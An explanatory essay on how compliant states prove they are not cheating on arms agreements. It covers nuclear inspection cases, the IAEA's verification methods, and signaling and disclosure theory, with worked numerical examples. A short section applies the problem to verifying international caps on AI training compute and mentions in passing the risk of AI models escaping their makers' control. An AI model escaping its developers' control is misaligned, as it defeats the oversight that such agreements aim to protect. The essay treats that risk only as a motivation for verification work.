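# Costly transparency: how compliant states try to prove they are not cheating

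## What does a compliant state have to prove, and why is its word not enough?

Costly transparency is openness that a government volunteers to show that it is keeping an agreement, at some sacrifice of money, secrets, security or standing. Most of the experience with it comes from arms control, because arms treaties forbid things that a state can hide, such as a bomb programme, a stock of nerve agent or a laboratory growing anthrax. A compliant state is one that keeps the agreement now, whatever it did in the past. From outside, it may look exactly like a concealed violator, which breaks the agreement and hides the breach. The compliant state wants outsiders to see the difference, but saying that it complies does little to convince them.

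### The tunnels at Kumchang-ni

In the 1990s American officials worried about an underground site at Kumchang-ni, in North Korea. Satellite photographs from 1989 showed tunnels and pipelines under construction there, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. The military crew working there had also built Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, and the heaps of soil suggested a cavity big enough for a reactor or a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel. Dams and a pipeline could have cooled a reactor. South Korean reports collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* put the cavity's volume at 400,000 cubic metres, enough for a 200-megawatt-class reactor.

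In the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its nuclear programme. A new reactor of the type at Yongbyon would have broken that deal. North Korean officials said the site was a food store, which the deal allowed, and asked for $300 million to let the Americans inspect it.

Their answer was worth nothing as evidence, and this would have been so even if it were true. A government storing grain would say "grain". So would a government building a reactor, since admitting it would wreck the deal. In terms of probability, an observer who starts with some odds of violation against compliance should multiply those odds by

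P(denial, if violating) / P(denial, if complying).

If compliant and cheating governments both always deny cheating, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a denial doesn't change the odds. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of a hidden reactor before the denial should still think so afterwards. Silence would be informative, so both kinds of government have a good reason to deny. To change the estimate, a state has to offer something that a violator could not offer as easily or as safely.

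A visit changed the American assessment of Kumchang-ni. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, reported that North Korea dropped its demand for cash in March 1999. The United States promised a pilot project for growing potatoes and continued to send food aid, which it insisted was purely humanitarian. That May, a team of fourteen spent three days at the site, measuring and filming the tunnels at their own pace and by their own plan. They found the excavation almost complete, most of it bare rock, and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The State Department concluded that "at present" the site did not violate the Agreed Framework, in a statement that appears in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999).

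### The asymmetry of evidence

A half-built reactor at Kumchang-ni would have settled the argument immediately, but the team found none, and its result cleared only one set of tunnels. A second visit in May 2000 confirmed the result. Though accurate, it had no bearing on the dispute in 2002, when the United States confronted North Korea over suspected uranium enrichment and North Korea expelled the international inspectors, as NTI recounts in *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*.

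Finding one hidden weapon proves a violation, but no number of clean inspections can prove that there is none; they only make a violation less likely. If a visit has an 80% chance of exposing a forbidden plant that exists (the detection probability), a clean visit multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.2. This lowers the observer's estimate from 30% to about 8%. A second clean visit lowers it below 2%, but only if the two visits are independent. If the first team missed the plant because it stood in a valley that nobody had thought of, the second team will probably miss it too, and the estimate stays near 8%.

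Inspectors meet the same arithmetic inside a single warehouse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the Vienna organisation whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not go into bombs. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) gives a basic formula for how many containers in a store to check:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the highest chance of missing a diversion that the inspectors will tolerate, and D is the fewest containers a government would have to empty to get the amount it wants. With 1,000 containers and a β of 5%, the inspectors must check 259 if the government needs the contents of ten containers. If it needs only one, they must check 950, and bringing β to zero means checking all 1,000. The formula assumes that measurements are almost free of error, so it slightly overstates what inspectors can detect.

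The formula also assumes that inspectors know N, which they initially take from the state's own declaration. It helps them decide how thoroughly to inspect a store they know about, but it doesn't help them with stores they don't know about.

### Correct and complete

Inspectors call a declaration correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that should be listed. Suppose a government declares three stores of enriched uranium with 100 kilograms in each, and inspectors weigh the material and find 300 kilograms. The declaration is correct. If the government also has 40 kilograms in a fourth store that it did not declare, the declaration is still correct but incomplete, and it omits the material inspectors most need to know about.

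For about twenty years the IAEA mostly checked that states' declarations were correct, by visiting declared facilities and verifying declared material. These checks could miss undeclared production, as they did in Iraq. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), Kelley, an American weapons engineer who took part in the inspections of South Africa, Iraq and Libya, describes a fertilizer plant at Al Qaim that American aircraft bombed on the third night of the 1991 air campaign. The plant turned out to be a major undeclared producer of yellowcake (refined uranium ore). The IAEA had not known about it, although American intelligence had. After the war, the agency's member states made clear that they expected it to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. Checking completeness takes longer. In South Africa, the agency finished checking the correctness of the first declaration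 by 1995 but did not conclude until 2010 that it could account for all the country's nuclear material.

A declaration that nobody can check is not much better than a denial. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that same month, and by November 2026 inspectors had still not seen the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency did not know the plant's exact location or "whether it contains nuclear material", according to a passage quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. Iran had said in February, in a letter that the IAEA (2026) reproduced in part, that the attacks and the continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and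 materially impracticable". That may well be sincere, but a government with something to hide at Isfahan could give the same reason.

### Three kinds of past

Outsiders also have to work out whether a state has never violated the agreement, has violated it and stopped, or is violating it now. A state that has stopped is just as compliant as one that never started, but it has more to prove, because it has already shown that it can hide a programme and must account for what became of the old one.

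The three best-known nuclear cases, South Africa, Libya and Iraq, all concern the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which every member except China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States forgoes nuclear weapons. South Africa never violated the treaty, because it built its bombs before joining in 1991 and had already dismantled them by then. Libya violated it with a clandestine programme, which it gave up after the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq violated it until the war of 1991 and had long since stopped by 2003, but the governments that invaded did not believe it had.

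*Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a study of inspections in these three countries and North Korea, concludes that technical capability never limited what inspectors could achieve. The outcome depended mainly on how much the inspected state wanted to demonstrate compliance. South Africa and Libya wanted to, and inspectors finished reasonably fast. That seems right about how inspections get done, but a willing state may still fail to persuade anyone. By Kelley's account, Iraq reversed course in 2003 and cooperated extensively, and the IAEA documented that no nuclear programme of any kind remained, but the invasion went ahead.

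### Conduct and intentions

Inspectors can check what a state has and what it is doing, but not what it will decide to do next year. According to FAS, the American experts judged Kumchang-ni unsuitable for a plutonium reactor in its current shape and badly designed for a reprocessing plant, but added that so large an underground space could house such a facility later "with substantial modifications". North Korea's news agency announced that the country's "transparency" had refuted the suspicion. The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, was more careful, pointing out that the United States had secured a right to return because it still wanted to settle what the tunnels were for (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea*, 1999). The news agency had a fair point about North Korea's conduct, but Rubin was asking about its intentions, which inspectors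 could not establish by measuring the tunnels.

In February 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a Washington research group, reported a probable high-explosives test site at Kumchang-ni. Weapons designers need such tests to work out how to compress a bomb's core. The suspected work is in the same locality, though not necessarily in the same tunnels.

Repeated access partly solves the problem, because inspectors who are still in the country next year can check what the state does then. In South Africa, the IAEA monitored machine tools and presses from the old weapons programme until 2004, by which time their new owners were clearly using them for something else. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, wanted a similar standing arrangement for Iran. "Intentions are not enough," he said in June 2026, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to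 nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*. A compliant state can therefore prove at most that it is complying now, and promise early warning if it stops. The value of that warning depends on how quickly the state could resume the banned work.

### The forms openness takes

The least demanding form of transparency is the declaration, a written statement of what the state has and where. It commits the government to specific claims that could turn out to be false. Records (operating logs, inventories, purchase orders), if they still exist, let inspectors test whether the declared figures are consistent with one another. Inspectors can also interview the scientists and technicians who worked on the programme, whose memories may contradict a false account. Finally, they can visit sites to see, measure and photograph them.

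Sampling can reveal older activity. Inspectors wipe a surface with very clean cloth, and a laboratory analyses particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across to learn what nuclear material people have handled there. Inspectors still have to work out what a positive result means. In South Africa they unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium, the kind that can fuel a bomb, at a site for explosive tests. They traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural and enriched uranium and contaminated one with the other.

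Continuous monitoring covers the days between visits, using cameras to record storage halls and seals to show whether anyone has opened a container. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications on the ground, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

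### Ordinary safeguards and transparency visits

Most of this activity is routine and obligatory. The NPT requires each member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. "Safeguards" is the agency's word for its technical means of checking. The state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors then look for diversion of that material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere else in the country. The IAEA acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible. It aims to provide "credible assurances" and to deter cheating through the risk of early detection.

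Under such an agreement alone, inspectors have few tools for testing completeness. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that dates from 1997, entitles them to more information and to more places. Its effect is visible in how much the agency is prepared to conclude. For 2024 the IAEA counted 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. For 75 of them it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities; for another 61 it could conclude this only about the declared material. So a government can sign everything on offer and still wait years for the stronger finding. (By June 2026 the number with both agreements had risen to 140, on the count of the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna.)

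When the agency wants to see a place that its routine rights do not cover, it can in theory demand a special inspection. It tried this with Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, but Kelley thinks that it has in practice forfeited the right through disuse, because such a demand on a sovereign state can set off a major crisis. Instead, it arranges a "transparency visit", which is informal, generally cooperative, and can be described by both sides as voluntary. South Africa opened its former weapons sites on these terms in 1993, although neither the NPT nor its safeguards agreement obliged it to. Outsiders stand to learn most about the state itself from this voluntary access, because a violator that belongs to the NPT also has to admit routine inspectors and will have planned for them, but would find it harder to plan for an invitation to go anywhere else.

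### The same question about AI

Artificial intelligence could raise the problem again. Developers create an AI model through a training run, a computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well, often over weeks or months on many specialised chips. The chips are housed in a data center, a building with the power supply and cooling they need. Compute is the amount of calculation a training run takes, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. More compute has generally meant more capable models, so governments that fear what such models might do (help somebody build a weapon, say, or escape their makers' control) might agree to cap the size of training runs or pause the largest. Each would hesitate to hold back unless it could see that its rivals were holding back too, and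 it is hard to tell from outside how a data center is being used. Its operator can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, which such an agreement would presumably permit, or to carry out a training run above the cap.

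## When does openness tell compliant states apart from cheats?

A denial is weak evidence because a cheat can issue one as easily as a compliant state can. Employers have the same problem with job applicants, who all claim to be good workers, and the standard theory of how to get around it began with them. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Education in his example doesn't make anyone more productive, but the employer can still learn from it as long as good workers find it easier to acquire than bad ones.

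Suppose less productive workers produce 1 and more productive workers produce 2. Education level y costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2, counting time and strain as well as fees. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least some level y\* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studies to that level nets 2 − y\*, which is less than the 1 they would get with no education if y\* is above 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − y\*/2, which is more than 1 if y\* is below 2. So any y\* between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly, and the employer's experience keeps confirming the rule, because everyone hired at the higher wage produces 2.

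Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the two kinds choose differently, so that the choice reveals the kind. Under pooling, both kinds make the same choice, so observers can't use it to tell them apart. Spence calls the difference in cost his critical assumption. If education cost both groups y, every worker would compare 2 − y\* with 1 and make the same decision.

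Sorting can also leave everyone worse off. With equal numbers in the two groups, an employer who ignored education would pay everyone 1.5. Under any of the sorting rules, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive ones keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education. Compliant states could end up worse off in the same way, accepting openness that they wouldn't have needed if nobody cheated.

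### A model of the invitation

A government deciding whether to invite inspectors faces a similar choice, with one addition: the inspectors may find something. Let R be what the government gains if outsiders come to believe that it complies, c the cost of opening up, L the loss if inspectors expose a violation, and p the detection probability. Staying closed counts as zero. If inspectors never raise a false alarm, a compliant state that opens gets

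R − c,

and a violator that opens gets, on average,

(1 − p)R − pL − c.

The compliant state opens if R is greater than c. The violator stays closed if its average is negative, which rearranges to

p > (R − c)/(R + L).

Openness separates compliant states from violators only if both conditions hold. With R = 10, c = 3 and L = 20, the compliant state gains 7 by opening, and the violator stays closed when the detection probability p is above 7/30, or about 23%. At p = 50%, the violator would lose 8 on average by opening, so it stays closed. At p = 10%, it would gain 4 on average, so it opens too, and outsiders cannot tell the two states apart.

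If openness is free (c = 0), the compliant state still opens, and the violator still stays closed as long as p is above 10/30, or one third. Openness can therefore separate the two even when it costs the compliant state nothing.

The reverse experiment keeps the cost and removes the risk. With p = 0, both kinds of state get R − c from opening. Both open if c is 3 or 9, and neither opens if c is 11, so no value of c makes only the compliant state open. The violator's risk of exposure is what separates them. A cost that falls equally on both still makes the gamble a little less attractive to the violator, which is why the threshold drops from 33% to 23% when c rises from 0 to 3.

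Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender, but need not be costly to the honest one. "Costly transparency" is therefore a slightly unfortunate name. A government that points to the millions it has spent on hosting inspectors, or to the secrets it has given up, has shown only that it badly wants outsiders to believe it, and a violator may want that just as badly.

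If opening costs too much, compliant states stay closed like violators, and staying closed is no evidence of guilt. When c is 12 and R is 10, for example, a compliant state loses 2 by opening. Military secrets are one common reason for a high c. False alarms also deter compliant states. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability f, opening is worth 10 − 3 − 30f to it, and it stays closed once f exceeds 7/30, the same 23% as before. Inspections therefore separate the two kinds only if they catch violators more than 23% of the time and wrongly accuse compliant states less than 23% of the time.

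### Where the two kinds of state differ

The model gives both kinds of state the same R and the same c, but real governments may differ in either. Suppose a violator cares much more about finishing its weapon than about the trade that a clean reputation would bring, so it values being believed at 2 while a compliant state values it at 10. Then a c of 3 is enough to deter the violator from opening up, even if inspectors would detect nothing. But a violator could easily value being believed more than a compliant state does, because belief may give it both the trade and the time to finish the weapon undisturbed. If that raises its R to 15, the detection probability has to exceed 12/35, or about 34%, to deter it from opening up.

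Costs can also differ between compliant states and violators, as Spence's original condition requires. An inspection that only annoys the staff of an innocent laboratory may force a guilty one to stop work for months. If the interruption adds 8 to the violator's cost, the total is 11, which exceeds the benefit of 10, so the violator stays closed at any value of p.

Payment for access works as a negative cost. North Korea, for example, asked for $300 million to open the tunnels at Kumchang-ni. With R and L as before and a net payment of 3 to the host, the violator opens unless the detection probability p exceeds 13/30, or 43%. A paid visit can therefore still be informative, but the inspectors have to be better at detecting violations than if the host were not paid.

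The penalty matters as much as the inspectors' skill. If other governments would do nothing about a violation, L is zero and p has to exceed 70%. L is also easy to overestimate, because it measures only what exposure adds to the consequences of staying closed. Where outsiders already treat a refusal almost as proof of guilt, a violator has less to lose by letting the inspectors in and hoping they find nothing. If L is 2, p has to exceed 58%.

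### When violators can hide things first

In these calculations, p is the chance of detection that the violator expects when inspectors arrive, after preparing as well as it can. A violator facing a 70% chance of detection would lose 14 on average by opening. If it can first remove the equipment and wash the floors, cutting the chance to 10%, it gains 4 on average, minus the cost of the clean-up.

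Some evidence is harder for a host to manipulate than the rest. Spence borrowed from Robert Jervis, a scholar of international relations, a distinction between signals, which the sender can manipulate, and indices, which it cannot. An invitation to inspect is a signal, while what the inspectors find is closer to an index, but only to the extent that the host cannot alter it. At Kumchang-ni, about two months passed between North Korea dropping its demand for cash and the Americans arriving, which was enough time to remove machinery but not to change the shape of a cavern cut into rock.

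If violators can hide enough to make opening worthwhile, both kinds of state open and everything depends on the inspection itself. Bayes' rule, the updating of odds already applied to clean visits, gives its worth. For an observer who starts with a 40% estimate of a violation, a clean result leaves

0.4(1 − p) / [0.4(1 − p) + 0.6].

If inspectors had a 70% chance of detecting a violation (p = 0.7), finding nothing lowers the estimated probability of a violation to about 17%. At p = 0.1, the estimate falls only to 37.5%, so the inspection provides little evidence of compliance. The two inspections may look identical on television. If an official believes the chance of detection was 70% when the host had secretly cut it to 10%, the official's estimate of a violation will be less than half what it should be.

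These figures assume the state had no choice about the inspection. If it chose to invite the inspectors, that choice may be informative too. Suppose outsiders reward an open state in proportion to their confidence that it is compliant, so that 80% confidence earns it 8 instead of 10, while a state that stays closed gets nothing. Keep c = 3, L = 20 and the 40% prior. Assume hiding is free, and let p be the chance of detection that remains after any hiding. The results are as follows.

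| Detection probability | Violators that choose to open | Estimate of violation after a clean voluntary inspection | After a clean compulsory inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | all | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 20% | about 27% | 12.5% | about 35% |
| 70% | none | 0% | about 17% |

In the middle row, about a quarter of violators open to inspection. If none did, outsiders would believe every state that opened, and a violator could profit by joining them. If all did, outsiders would be so doubtful that the reward would no longer justify the risk. The outcome is stable at about a quarter because a violator is then indifferent between opening and staying closed. An inspection that finds nothing then cuts the estimated chance that a state is cheating from 40% to 12.5%, even though it had only a 20% chance of catching a violator. Most of that drop occurs because most violators never invited an inspection.

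The zero in the last row is unrealistic because it assumes that every violator judges its chances correctly. If one violator in ten misjudges them and opens to inspection anyway, a clean result at p = 0.7 leaves about a 2% chance that the state is cheating. Even so, a clean result from the same team with the same instruments is much more persuasive when the host was free to refuse the inspection.

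### Kydd's theory of reassurance

Governments worry about what another state is secretly doing, but also about what kind of state it is and whether it would take advantage of them if they relaxed. The main theory about this second worry is Andrew Kydd's. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he found that trustworthy states can reassure one another through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. He extended the theory in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

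Letting inspectors in is one such risk. In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) studied the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a whole class of missiles. They argue that accepting verification was itself an act of trust, because a government that does so also accepts that it is vulnerable. Kydd, too, studied this period, applying his theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

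Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model as a game that two states play twice. In each round, each state cooperates or defects. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits a partner that cooperates, 0 if both defect and −1 if its partner exploits it. A hostile state's payoffs differ only in that it gets 2 for exploiting its partner and 1 for mutual cooperation. Neither state knows which kind the other is, and the level of trust, t, is the probability that the partner is benign. The first round's payoffs are multiplied by a factor α, so that the first round can matter less than the second.

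Consider a hostile state that thinks of cooperating in the first round in order to exploit its partner in the second. Suppose benign partners cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect. Against a benign partner, the disguise earns α where an open betrayal would have earned 2α. Against a hostile partner, it earns −α instead of 0. The disguise therefore costs α whoever the partner is. What it buys is a payoff of 2 in the second round, but only if the partner is benign, so it is worthwhile only if

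α < 2t.

A benign state also loses α by cooperating with a hostile partner. With a benign partner, however, it gains α immediately and 2 later, so it takes the risk if

t(2 + α) > (1 − t)α.

When trust is one third, the first move tells hostile states apart from benign ones if α is between 2/3 and 2. Below 2/3, hostile states start to imitate benign ones, and above 2, benign states are afraid to make the first move.

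Distrustful states can still find such a range by starting smaller, which is why Kydd concluded that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The mathematics supports him, but the range is narrow when trust is low. With trust at one in ten, the stakes have to lie between 0.2 and 0.25 of what the second round is worth. A government would need to judge how much its first concession matters, both to itself and to a rival it barely knows, with an accuracy that few governments have.

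### The theory in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes then tested the game on people in a 2021 *Journal of Conflict Resolution* study. They recruited 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, for 18 sessions at Purdue University and collected 8,046 observations. In each game, the computer paired two players at random and told each their own type, benign or hostile, but only the odds of the other's. Those odds, the level of trust, were one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round stakes took six values, from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second round. Players earned real money. In the second round, a benign player got $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for exploiting their partner, $0.33 if both defected and nothing if exploited. Between rounds, players guessed each other's type, earning 50 cents if correct, and stated how sure they were.

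The results matched what Kydd's theory implies. Benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest, so riskier cooperation was better evidence of good intentions. The observers noticed this and raised their trust more when the stakes were higher. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating at intermediate stakes, where cooperative moves were both fairly common and fairly credible.

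However, benign players cooperated less often than predicted. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, two benign players should always have cooperated in the second round. Averaged over the levels of trust, they did so just over 40% of the time at best, and even with high trust the best figure was 54%. With low trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time at intermediate stakes, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that initial mistrust doesn't matter.

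Much of the shortfall came from excessive pessimism. Benign players defected in 43.4% of the first-round choices where they should have cooperated. With high trust and stakes of 0.6, players who cooperated first earned $0.91 on average, compared with $0.65 for those who defected first. Players who defected also identified their partner's type correctly less often (65% of the time, against 79% for those who cooperated) and raised their trust less when they saw a partner cooperate.

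Yoder and Haynes take this as limited support for offensive realism, which holds that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and so must assume the worst. They reject it as an account of what rational states must do, but think it may describe how some people behave. The players were students playing for a dollar. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that experienced officials might come closer to the theory, though it is not obvious that they would. The bigger limitation here is that the game has no inspectors. A hostile player who cooperated in the first round ran no risk of being searched, so the experiment tests Kydd's kind of signal but not the effect of exposure.

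### Reasons why good states may still fail

Some theorists doubt that the trouble is only psychological. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, built a model in which rational states fail to cooperate even when each is certain that the other is trustworthy. The states are unsure about their situation, in particular whether current military technology gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, and each gets a slightly inaccurate reading of this. Suppose both plan to cooperate whenever their reading is above some safety threshold. A state whose reading is just above the threshold knows that the other's may well be just below it, in which case the other will defect. Given the model's payoffs, that risk is enough to make the first state defect too. This raises the threshold, and the same argument applies at each new threshold until neither state cooperates at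 any reading. In many versions of the model, talking beforehand doesn't help.

This argument doesn't refute Kydd's because, as Yoder and Haynes point out, the states in it can only exchange messages that require no sacrifice to send. But it does show that a state could prove its good faith completely and still leave its rival afraid, if the rival feared something else.

Yoder's 2026 paper raises difficulties that apply more directly to openness. A state that expects to grow stronger has good reason to behave well while it is weak, so its cooperation today is poor evidence of how it will behave once others can no longer restrain it. Cooperative gestures also tend to expose honest states to danger, which makes them reluctant to cooperate and makes it easier for dishonest states to pass as honest. Finally, outsiders may not know which issue a gesture is about. A government might open a nuclear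 site because it has given up the bomb, or because it needs a loan and has moved the work elsewhere. Yoder concludes that reassuring a rival is possible but systematically harder than convincing it that one is ready to fight.

### Reassurance in private and in public

A state can also choose how many people watch. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, modelled two groups whose members meet generation after generation. Each group is either normal, preferring peace if it feels safe, or bad, always fighting. Each member remembers only whether the opponent it met when young seemed peaceful, and this memory is sometimes wrong. Before each meeting, the older party can send a costly private reassurance.

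They find that if reassurance costs too little, bad groups imitate it and it stops being convincing, and if it costs too much, nobody sends it. At costs in between, bad groups imitate it just often enough to leave the listener undecided. More mistrust narrows the range of costs at which normal groups will send it. Costless messages convey nothing, since every sender wants the listener to be peaceful, but the paper argues that even a tiny cost can make them partly informative if, as in Spence's condition, it weighs more heavily on bad senders.

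According to the paper, private reassurance makes conflicts between normal groups less likely to start but no shorter once they have started. In its equilibrium, only senders with alarming memories offer reassurance. The proof that senders with good memories stay silent seems to contain a mistake. By the paper's own formula, a sender gains more from reassurance when the listener is more likely to be normal. Senders with good memories think a normal listener more likely, so they should be more willing to send the message, but the proof reverses the inequality. The equilibrium does not hold as stated, and the findings on how conflicts start and how long they last need a new argument.

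The results about publicity are more robust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov let some of the messages leak, along with what happened next. A single leaked success can then lead both groups to permanent peace, and a single leaked failure to permanent conflict. After a leaked failure, everyone who knows of it expects the next attempt to fail too, and expecting conflict is reason enough to fight. "Permanent" is surely too strong for real governments, which remember more than one event and can change their minds. But if outsiders tend to read an inconclusive inspection as a failed one, a compliant state has some reason to hold its first inspections quietly and publish the results later.

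## Why might a compliant state refuse to open up?

One argument holds that a state with nothing to hide has no reason to turn inspectors away, so a refusal amounts to a confession. In 1981, two economists worked out the conditions under which this argument is valid.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, described a seller whose boxes may hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet or be vague about it, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If buyers expect an unlabelled box to hold 50 apples, the average, a seller with more than 50 gains by labelling the box. The remaining unlabelled boxes then hold 25 apples on average, so a seller with more than 25 gains by labelling too. The average keeps falling until only empty boxes go unlabelled, a process economists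 call unraveling. Grossman's buyers skip the intermediate steps and take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven.

If states are either compliant or not, and every compliant state can prove its compliance without any downside, all compliant states will do so. An outsider who sees a refusal can then infer a violation in one step, raising an estimate of, for example, 40% to 100%.

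Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is bad. Milgrom acknowledged that this requires costless communication and a buyer who can check each claim as well as the statement "I have reported everything I know". An arms inspector would call checking that statement "verifying completeness".

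Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Outsiders could reason the same way about a guided tour. If a government chooses five of its forty laboratories to show them, they will probably assume that the other thirty-five look at least as suspicious as the most suspicious of the five.

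### Costly proof and missing proof

Unraveling stops early if proof costs something. Suppose labelling a box costs as much as ten apples. A seller with 20 apples nets the value of 10 after paying for the label, and would get the same without it, because unlabelled boxes now hold between 0 and 20 apples and sell for the average, 10. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples therefore don't label their boxes, including many whose boxes are far from empty. If the label costs 25 apples, sellers with fewer than 50 don't label theirs.

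Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia introduced the cost of publishing into disclosure theory in 1982 and 1983. Verrecchia studied a company manager deciding whether to release news that will move the share price. According to Richarson's summary in *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), the manager publishes only news above a certain threshold, which rises with the cost of publishing. In slides on the paper, Zhu adds that this cost may fall with time, which could explain why some news comes out late. Likewise, a government might open its files once the secrets in them are out of date.

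Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that businesses disclose more than is good for society, and that the government should subsidise sales without disclosure. This may not justify a state in refusing inspections, because states can misrepresent information, and Jovanovic warned that the result seems to depend on nobody being able to do so.

A compliant state may also have no proof to offer. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that a competitor could not use. One answer is that outsiders do not know whether a silent manager has any information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, and buyers cannot tell a bad result from an inconclusive one.

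A compliant state can be unable to prove its compliance because its records were lost in a fire or civil war, or because the people who remember the programme have died. Suppose that proof is free and that, out of 100 states, 40 are violators and 60 are compliant, but 15 of the compliant states no longer have any proof. The other 45 prove their compliance, so a state that shows nothing is a violator with probability 40/55, or about 73%.

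### How much a refusal proves

Now suppose every compliant state has proof, but revealing it is costly. Again 40 states in 100 are violators, and none of them opens up. Each of the 60 compliant states would gain 10 from opening up, but their costs are spread evenly from 0 to 20. The 30 with costs below 10 open up, and the other 30 stay closed. Of the 70 closed states, 40 are violators, so a refusal raises the estimated chance that a state is a violator from 40% to about 57%.

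The chance that a state refusing to open up is in violation depends on how many compliant states find openness too costly. If compliant states' costs reached at most 12, only ten of them would stay closed, and the chance would be 80%. If the maximum were 40, the number staying closed would be 45, and the chance would be 47%, hardly more than before the refusal.

The figure of 57% is also an average over states that outsiders cannot tell apart. If they know that opening would cost a particular state 15, more than it could gain, they learn nothing from its refusal. If they know the cost is 5, a refusal shows that the state is cheating. To interpret a refusal, outsiders therefore need to know what openness would have cost that state.

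They can also punish refusals. With a penalty of 6 for staying closed, compliant states open if their costs are below 16. Only 12 compliant states then stay closed, so a state that refuses has a 77% chance of being a violator. But those 12 innocent states are punished too. The penalty also gives violators more reason to open. In the earlier example, a 23% chance of detection was enough to keep them from opening, but with the penalty it takes a 43% chance.

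### Coe and Vaynman's two limits on openness

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) trace much of the cost of opening up to the risk that the state asking for reassurance could use what it learns in a war.

In their model, two states repeatedly divide something both want. The host could arm itself, and the monitor wants to prevent this. In each period the monitor either ends the game by taking costly action, such as war or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a division. The host opens or closes itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to arm. Arming costs k per period and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the host is open. But openness may also help the monitor and hurt the host if they fight.

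Without a deal, the host arms, and it stays closed because the monitor could exploit whatever it saw. Coe and Vaynman point out in an appendix that the host isn't trying to conceal the arming, which both sides expect.

Under a deal, the host promises not to arm and the monitor offers it a better division. The host will not cheat secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here S is what the two states save by avoiding conflict, so it is the most the monitor can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the host would be with its new weapons than if the monitor caught and punished it. The discount factor δ, slightly below 1, makes next period's payoffs count for a little less. The left side is what the host can expect to lose when its cheating is discovered, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

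Suppose the disputed goods are worth 100 over the whole game (δ = 0.99). A war against a closed host would leave the monitor with 55 and the host with 35, so peace saves 10. A newly armed host could get 65, so G is 30. If k is 0.1 and λ is 5%, the deal holds only if τ is at least 9.5% per period. If λ is 10%, meaning the host can arm about twice as fast, τ must be at least 21%.

This is the lower bound on openness. If satellites and spies can reach it unaided, the monitor doesn't need inspectors. If they can't, the host has to open up, and then there is an upper bound as well. The monitor must prefer the deal to attacking a host whose secrets it has just learned, and the host must prefer it to expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The deal can satisfy both only if

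1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

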